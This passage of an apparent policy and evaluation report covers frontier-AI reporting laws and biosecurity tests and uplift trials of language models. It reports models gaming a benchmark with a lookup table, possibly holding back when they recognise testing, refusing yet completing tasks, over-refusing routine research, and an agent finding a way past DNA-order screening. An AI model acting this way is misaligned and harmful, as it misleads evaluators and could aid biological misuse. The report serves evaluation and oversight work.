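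Anthropic has also promised to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer would look for missed deadlines but would not judge whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were correct.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California figure. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market then. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the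 power to enforce the rules, including by fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not specify how often a company must test. The timetable is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses still has duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it meets them.

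The Code puts light and full assessments on separate schedules. During development, a signatory runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points it defines in advance. These points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access. Before the model goes on the market, the signatory does a full assessment and writes a Model Report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models and can also test them. The report is normally due by the time of release, although the Code allows a short delay in some cases.

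A signatory must update the report when it has reason to believe that its case for releasing the model has been materially undermined, for example by further training, a new tool, a serious incident or evidence that the original tests were invalid. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip this regular update if the model's abilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The exception for unchanged models is awkward because a company can hardly know that a model's abilities are unchanged without testing it again. UK AISI's results with larger token budgets show how much a model can gain without retraining.

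The deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter. A signatory has two days to send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must also review its whole safety framework at least once a year.

### California turns the framework into a duty

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but leaves most of the content to the company. The developer must explain in the framework how it assesses whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the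 change within 30 days.

The state requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Each company decides which modifications are substantial enough to require another report, but a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides.

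A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office. This deadline does not itself require a new test every three months. The duty to test comes from the developer's own framework, which the law requires it to follow. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

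A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. The penalty section covers large developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. For the smallest of these, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the European maximum. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the section sets no fine for failing to do so.

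A company that wants to promise more than the legal minimum has an incentive to do so in a voluntary policy rather than in its official framework. If the framework promises testing every three months, breaking that promise can lead to a fine, a risk the company avoids by making the promise in a voluntary policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers readers to separate compliance frameworks for laws such as SB 53, so whether a late Risk Report would break California law depends on what Anthropic's compliance framework promises.

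### New York, Illinois and the federal challenge

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to revise it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* finds that the two states require identical frameworks. It describes New York's transparency reports and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use in much the same terms as California's.

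New York is stricter about incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it has occurred. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and help pay for the office. A company that operates a frontier model in the state without a current statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The maximum penalty for failing to publish or report, making false statements or breaching the company's own framework is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments cut these maximums from $10 million and $30 million.

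The new office may matter more than the fines because New York could use it to tighten the state's reporting schedule without passing another law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's powers to make and enforce rules as broad, and Morrison Foerster notes that the office may add reporting requirements.

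Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The maximum penalties are the same as in New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which a regulator cannot easily do from the company's own summaries.

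The federal government could still override all three laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that nobody has formally introduced, would block for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

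SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law or strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government.

### Which models the compute threshold misses

Under California law, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties, including transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports, apply only to its "frontier models", each of which must exceed 10^26 operations on its own.

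If a large company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a year later uses better methods to train a more capable one with 6 × 10^25, it must publish a transparency report for the older model but not for the new one. Anthropic is close to this position, since by its own count most of its 2026 models fell below the threshold. Counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would not change this, because California's total and Anthropic's figure both already include them, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic has not said which models fall below the threshold. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that several of the Opus models do, and that the larger Mythos and Fable models may not.

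Whistleblower protections cover more models. An employee who works on critical safety incidents at a frontier developer can report a catastrophic risk from any of its "foundation models", a term with no compute threshold. So the developer in the example could not lawfully punish such an employee for warning the attorney general about the new model, even though it would not have to publish a transparency report on that model. Legislators could extend the other duties in the same way, so that training compute determines which companies are covered and the duties apply to all their most capable models.

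Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said, according to IT之家, that relying on the compute threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much computing other developers use, so OpenAI, whose models caused the incident, would have to confirm this. A lower threshold might not have been enough, because a break-in at another company could fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Otherwise the event must cause harm on the catastrophic scale, or involve a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

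Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations would bring more of its own models under the law. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. This makes the proposal more credible, since it goes against the company's immediate interest. But the new threshold would also go out of date. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about two years. Meanwhile, the law would continue to cover models that had fallen well behind the frontier.

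Compute has one large advantage for legislators: a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but cannot know the model's abilities until later. But outsiders cannot easily verify either the compute or the abilities. Developers usually keep their training compute secret, and McCandlish said that outside estimates of Anthropic's had generally been too high. An observer using those estimates might have thought SB 53 covered models that it did not.

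California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider how early a company can tell whether the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify the answer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, counts which companies to cover among the choices that will shape the law for years. In the EU, the Commission can already designate a model as posing systemic risk on the basis of its abilities and reach, even if it was trained with less than 10^25 operations. This partly makes up for models the threshold misses, provided officials find out about them in time.

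Developers have also discussed replacing compute with a measure closer to performance. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Pretraining loss would capture many of the efficiency gains that a count of operations misses, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, which the count at least partly captures. It also depends on the text used to measure it, so a regulator could compare two companies' figures only if both used the same text.

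The table sets out the main rules as they stood in early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's had not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Trigger | Interval or deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Calendar | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Public, with redactions; board and trust | None in the policy |
| | Release of a significantly more capable model | At release | Public | None in the policy |
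| | Internal model with significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risk | 30 days after Anthropic determines this | Public | None in the policy |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Planned release, major new agent or significant change | No fixed interval | Internal safety group; public summary | None in the framework |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Release | Model Report, normally by release | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act |
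| | Material change, or calendar for the most capable models | Update when needed and at least every 6 months, with exceptions | AI Office | Same |
| | Serious incident | First report in 2–15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Same |
| California SB 53 | Release or substantial modification of a frontier model | By release | Public | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
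| | Assessment of risk from internal use | Summary every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Same |
| | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Same |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Release or substantial modification of a frontier model | By release | Public | $1 million, then $3 million |
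| | Assessment of risk from internal use | Summary every 3 months | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Same |
| | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | The same office; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Same |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Calendar | Independent audit every year | Developer, from an outside auditor | $1 million, then $3 million |

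## What do tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning show?

Evaluators test models on biology in four main ways, none of which involves anyone handling a pathogen. They set exam questions, assign multistep work on a computer (agent tasks), have specialists interview the model, and check which requests it refuses. Question sets are quick to run and make models easy to compare, but they are the furthest from laboratory work. Agent tasks are more realistic because the model has to finish a job. In an interview, an expert can follow up a vague answer, as a determined user would. Refusal tests indicate what help a user is likely to get, whatever the model knows.

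### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that runs all four kinds of test, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety and 57 expert virologists. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. SecureBio chose laboratory methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons, and tried to include the tacit and visual knowledge that virologists need in the laboratory.

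Virologists score only 21.6% on this test, according to SecureBio's current chart, largely because a question can have several correct answers and they must select all of them. If a question lists five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, with independent errors, the expert gets the whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.74^5). On the same assumptions, a model that scores 61% judges each statement correctly about 91% of the time, which is a large advantage over the expert but smaller than the gap between their overall scores.

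The experts answered questions in their own areas, and SecureBio often gave them only a subset of the test, whereas models take all of it. The baseline therefore combines scores from people who answered different questions. It can shift a little when more experts take part or when SecureBio summarises their results differently, so a difference of less than a point between two published baselines means very little.

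Models first outscored the experts some time ago. GPT-5.5 scored 52% in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% without OpenAI's coding software, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 58%. A further gain of three points is hard to interpret because there are no higher human scores to compare it with.

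SecureBio also has question sets on general molecular biology and on a group of high-concern pathogens. Another set, World-Class Biology, has 96 questions that only a few specialists could answer. The model has to write its own answers, and graders check them against a list of points to include and errors to avoid. This makes guessing harder, but the test still assesses only written answers.

### Giving an agent a job

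An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools and correcting its own mistakes. One of SecureBio's benchmarks for agents includes designing DNA fragments that fit together and writing code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert on this benchmark but sometimes made elementary errors, such as indenting code incorrectly.

Another task tests whether an agent can get an order past the screening software that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards set a record on this task by reliably finding a known method that defeated one commercial screening algorithm. But SecureBio noted that the method would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out. The score measures only how often the software fails and doesn't account for the work an attacker would still have to do.

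Some developers of specialised biological AI tools keep the code private or vet users, because the tools could help someone design something harmful. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people get around these protections by modifying tools or building their own.

In October 2026, UK AISI and SecureBio asked agents to rebuild three published tools (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026, *ReproBAIT*). ProteinMPNN proposes protein sequences that fit a given structure. RFdiffusion3 generates protein structures, though the researchers tested only its ability to produce simple backbones. The third designs molecules, and the researchers withheld its name because its code is a commercial secret. The agents had the training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, but no internet access. They received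 the full paper about the tool in half the attempts and only its abstract in the other half.

A separate computer then ran each agent's tool and compared it with the original:

reproduction fidelity = agent's tool's score ÷ original tool's score × 100%

Four models each made three attempts at every tool under every condition, 72 attempts in all. The table gives average fidelity when the agents had the full paper. The last row is a control, in which the researchers ran the original developers' training code for the same 12 hours.

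| | Molecular design tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by looking up known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |
| Original training code | Not available | 89% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent success on RFdiffusion3 came from submitting a lookup table of known protein structures instead of building the tool. Between 86% and 98% of its "designs" were nearly identical to entries in a public database. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% on its best attempt, but almost none of its structures contained a beta sheet, a common element of natural proteins that appeared in 98 of the original tool's 100 structures. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore did not count any attempt as a clear reproduction. The control also scored zero, so 12 hours on one processor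 may not have been enough.

The scores above 100% also need careful interpretation, because an agent that optimizes only one metric can outperform a tool whose developers cared about several. For the molecular design tool, the metric was the share of its molecules that were chemically valid. All four models scored close to 100%, so the test could barely distinguish a good copy of the tool from a mediocre one.

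Some of the success with ProteinMPNN may have come from memory, since the tool is old and widely copied and its code is public. A second AI model checked the transcripts for details the agent had not been given, and flagged 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, compared with seven of the 48 others. Giving the models the full paper raised average fidelity on ProteinMPNN only from 84.5% to 92.2%, which would make sense if they had already memorized part of it.

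Even so, an average attempt cost only $12.73 for the molecular design tool, $19.22 for ProteinMPNN and $31.24 for RFdiffusion3. At those prices, keeping a simple tool's code private offers limited protection. However, the agents received the training data, which an outsider would have to find or assemble. The researchers suggest studying data controls further as a way to reduce misuse.

### Deciding what to do next

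Laboratory researchers often have to choose their next experiment from messy results, without a score like the one an agent can check between attempts at rebuilding a tool. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested agents on 20 such decisions from real drug discovery and genomics projects. They gave each agent the records that existed at the time, withheld what the laboratory did next, and graded the agent's choice against 20–22 criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

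The criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for choosing a different but sensible experiment. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better experiments. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice could not and might get much less from the same model.

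OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly notes that older benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. OpenAI's own benchmark, published in November 2026, uses 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data.

### Interviews and refusals

Three SecureBio biologists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning two early versions of GPT-5.5. When they asked about dangerous subjects, the models usually discussed concepts but withheld practical details. SecureBio thought this would limit how much the models helped novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from high-level advice about where a project was likely to get stuck. In another conversation, one version proposed a series of experiments that largely matched those in a study not yet published.

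A question set would have missed that, because whoever writes one has to decide in advance what counts as a good answer. But interviews are hard to repeat, and the models refused so often in two of the experts' fields that the experts struggled to find the limits of the models' knowledge. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's staff got around the refusals by interviewing a "railfree" variant, which has no filters and has not learned to refuse. They found that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

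Refusal tests need harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. SecureBio's test, BioTIER, has 542 prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

Other tests have found less precise safeguards. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compares how often AI systems refused 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. The concealed hazards were harder to recognise than an openly dangerous request, but a capable attacker would presumably disguise a request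 too.

Refusals also make capability scores harder to interpret. SecureBio usually reports refusal-corrected scores, which leave out the questions a model declined to answer. If a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets seven of the other ten right, its raw score is 7% and its corrected score is 70%. The raw score is closer to what an ordinary user would get. The corrected score is a better guide to what someone could get after defeating the safeguards, if the ten questions were about as hard as the other 90. Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on the corrected score, but it refused more than 90% of SecureBio's pathogen questions, so its score is based on few answers and is weak evidence that it knew more.

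The correction can also hide help that a model gave. On several protein design tasks, GPT-5.5 produced a refusal but then completed part or all of the work. On one of these tasks, every run included a refusal, yet the model still scored points. Counting only refusals would have made the safeguards appear to work.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. SecureBio delivered its first findings on October 30, received updated configurations on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) summarises the results.

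SecureBio compared several variants of the same model. The railfree variant showed the model's abilities most clearly. Another had its biology classifiers switched off but kept its trained refusals, so testers could see how well those refusals worked alone. Others had the full safeguards customers would encounter.

The early variant without classifiers scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. It scored about the same on a newer version of the test that is more resistant to shortcuts, which is some evidence that it did not rely on clues in the questions. It improved modestly on the pathogen questions but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology. SecureBio concluded that the model remained highly capable but was not a distinct step up in biology.

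On ReproBAIT, the railfree variant achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the original tools' performance, depending on the task. Given GPT-5.6 Sol's lookup tables, a score near 100% is not proof that an agent built a working tool until someone has examined what it built. On the DNA screening task, the railfree variant scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

The most important finding was that the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests on that same screening task, whereas earlier pre-release models, with their classifiers off, had refused every request. In some cases the Astra variant replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the rest of the task, but SecureBio warned that a user might be able to apply the same help to a dangerous sequence.

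SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request with the classifiers still off. The variants with full safeguards had refused every request, so someone who tested only the finished product would have missed the fault. The fault still mattered because an attacker might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted users.

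This is a good argument for giving outsiders access to more than the public version of a model, early enough that the developer can still change something. But the perfect score after the fix is less informative than it looks, because OpenAI knew by then which behaviour had failed, and a model can learn to refuse one kind of request without becoming more careful about others.

### OpenAI's exploratory tests

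OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for that threshold and made a little progress on the tests for Critical. He doubts that it deserves the Critical label in biology but is not confident, partly because it showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested and so might have held back.

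The Critical threshold involves new threats, which makes scientific creativity more relevant than knowledge of standard methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes several exploratory tests that bear on it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes them:

- In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers in a journal.
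- In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately, because an original method may not work and an effective one may be a copy.
- Sequitur Research had the model run a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in reality. It had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. The simulation assumed a well-equipped laboratory and used harmless organisms.

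OpenAI has not set a threshold score for a worrying level of help on the simulated laboratory test. That is reasonable for a new test, but it means the result cannot yet trigger any action. A simulation also includes only the mistakes its designers thought of, and other mistakes happen in real laboratories.

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a railfree variant would give them sensitive ideas about new threats. They used short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge might. They reported that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative. This result is reassuring about novices looking for ideas, but less so about the Critical threshold, which concerns experts, because an expert would ask much better questions.

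### Can a score say anything about real danger?

The main objection to biology benchmarks, which people within the field also make, is that a high score doesn't show that a model can do laboratory work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a model that scores 61% ranks far above a virologist who scores 22%, although only the virologist can grow a virus, which is the ability the test is supposed to warn about. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed the research in a 2026 preprint, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. The review focuses on what these evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk.

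Others had raised the problem earlier. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise accounts of how a model would add to the risk of physical harm and for realistic, properly controlled experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the practices of eight AI companies. Models had quickly reached the top of the public benchmarks, including those meant to test practical laboratory skills. Epoch AI found it hard to say what this implied, because such benchmarks almost always leave out many complications of real work.

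Testers largely accept this and have changed the tests they build. *2025 in Review* (Donoughe, 2026) says that SecureBio spent 2025 moving from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it "meaningfully expand[s] harmful biological capabilities". The agent tasks came out of that effort. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that Cai's team validated AI-written protocols in real laboratories. This shows that the models can produce more than plausible text, though a beginner may still fail with a protocol that works in a competent laboratory.

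Question sets were most useful when models did badly on them, because a developer could then argue that a model that knew less than a virologist was unlikely to replace one as an adviser. No leading developer can make that argument now. Higher scores also add little to the case that a model is dangerous, because the missing evidence is about what people can do with its advice. Trials with human participants can measure that directly.

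## Do people with an AI model get further than people without one?

An uplift trial compares people who attempt a task with a model to people who attempt the same task without one. Researchers usually recruit novices and randomly assign them to the two groups. Both groups can normally use the internet, but the comparison group must not use AI, which is harder to ensure now that search engines show AI summaries. In the largest laboratory trial so far, the organisers blocked AI tools on the comparison group's devices and on the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read forums such as Reddit but not post on them.

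Studies have to use a harmless task in place of the dangerous one. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a good substitute in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. It must be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong, and it should resemble what the imagined attacker would do. Where possible, an instrument should score it rather than an observer. Dividing the task into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one shows where a model helps. Few people should be able to do the task without a model, because if most of the comparison group succeeds, there is little room for improvement. But if the task is too hard, nearly everyone in both groups fails.

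Researchers can express the same result in several ways. Suppose 20 out of 100 people succeed with the internet and 40 out of 100 succeed with a model:

- difference = 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points
- risk ratio = 40% ÷ 20% = 2
- odds ratio = (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) = 2.67

Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio and so overestimate the effect. Trials also report a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If the interval for a ratio includes 1, the results do not rule out that the model made no difference.

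### Planning on paper

RAND, an American research organisation, published one of the first trials in January 2024. Twelve teams of three had up to seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference between the groups. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above. The plans generally had serious flaws. The trial had very little data, with only twelve plans across three groups. The chatbots were also public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the trial could not show what a model without safeguards would add.

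OpenAI's trial, published the same month, had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the experts used a research version that would answer sensitive questions. Graders marked the written answers out of 10. With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they are weak evidence that people who already know some biology may get more out of a model.

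Anthropic found a much larger gain in May 2025, when it tested Claude Opus 4. Novices had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those with the model averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. This result contributed to the decision to apply ASL-3 protections. The ratio could not have exceeded four, because the maximum score was 100%. If comparison groups get better at the task, the maximum possible ratio falls, so a smaller ratio in a later trial would not necessarily mean that the model was less helpful.

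Anthropic has since tested experts too, in a trial it reported in 2026. Biologists with doctorates achieved 64% of the available score with Claude Mythos Preview and 37% with the internet alone. The difference was significant, but graders judged that even the best plans were not fully viable.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that some early trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Their trial had 57 biology novices and eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and World-Class Biology. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did the long coding and agent tasks,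 mostly one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is probably an odds ratio or something similar rather than a ratio of average scores, because scores rose only about fourfold even on the most improved test. Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that experts also took.

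The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so a novice who copied out the model's answer would often have outscored one who tried to improve on it. The trial therefore largely measured the same thing as question sets given directly to a model. All the written results also came from just ten people, and some participants had experience testing AI models, which an ordinary novice would not have. But the trial did show that safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

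UK AISI found a large effect when it asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The figure of 4.7 that CSIS quotes is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54% of the model group had, which is 2.7 times as many. The institute scores such protocols out of 10, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. It has checked some protocols of this kind in a laboratory, but the non-experts in this study only had to write one.

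### Novices in a laboratory

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The employees had three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the ChatGPT group would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT had succeeded and either two or three without it (the paper's counts are inconsistent). Specialists helped anyone in either group who got stuck, which made the task easier for both.

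The research organisation Active Site ran a far larger trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All of them had four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

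Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells growing, join pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure the RNA in a sample. The middle three cover the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and completing all three was the main measure of success. The organisers kept the tasks biologically separate so participants could not combine the products into anything dangerous.

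Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled those from both groups together before testing, so the assessors did not know who had used a model. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance. After the trial, they lowered the passing mark for virus production because they had given participants too little material, but they did so before they knew who was in which group.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models either cutting a novice's chances of completing the tasks to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

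On individual tasks, the clearest gain was in growing cells. With models, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, but the researchers weakened this evidence by testing several tasks without correcting for the added chance of a fluke result.

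People with models also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models completed the step than of people without them. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but no benefit is still possible.

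### How large an effect could the trial detect?

Suppose 6 in 100 novices succeed without a model and each group has 75 people. Four or five people in the internet group will probably succeed. If five do, at least 13 people in the model group would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant on the test that Hong and colleagues used. A model that doubled a novice's chances, to 12 in 100, would produce nine successes on average, so the trial would usually fail to detect the effect.

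The probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size is called its power. Researchers usually want at least 80%. If p₁ is the success rate without a model, p₂ the rate with one and n the number of people in each group, the smallest difference that a trial can detect with 80% power is approximately:

p₂ − p₁ = (1.645 + 0.84) × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

The 1.645 comes from testing for a benefit at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With p₁ at 6% and n at 75, p₂ is about 19%, so the model would have to more than triple a novice's chances. The exact test the researchers used requires a slightly larger increase. To detect a doubling with the same power, they would have needed about 280 people in each group. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

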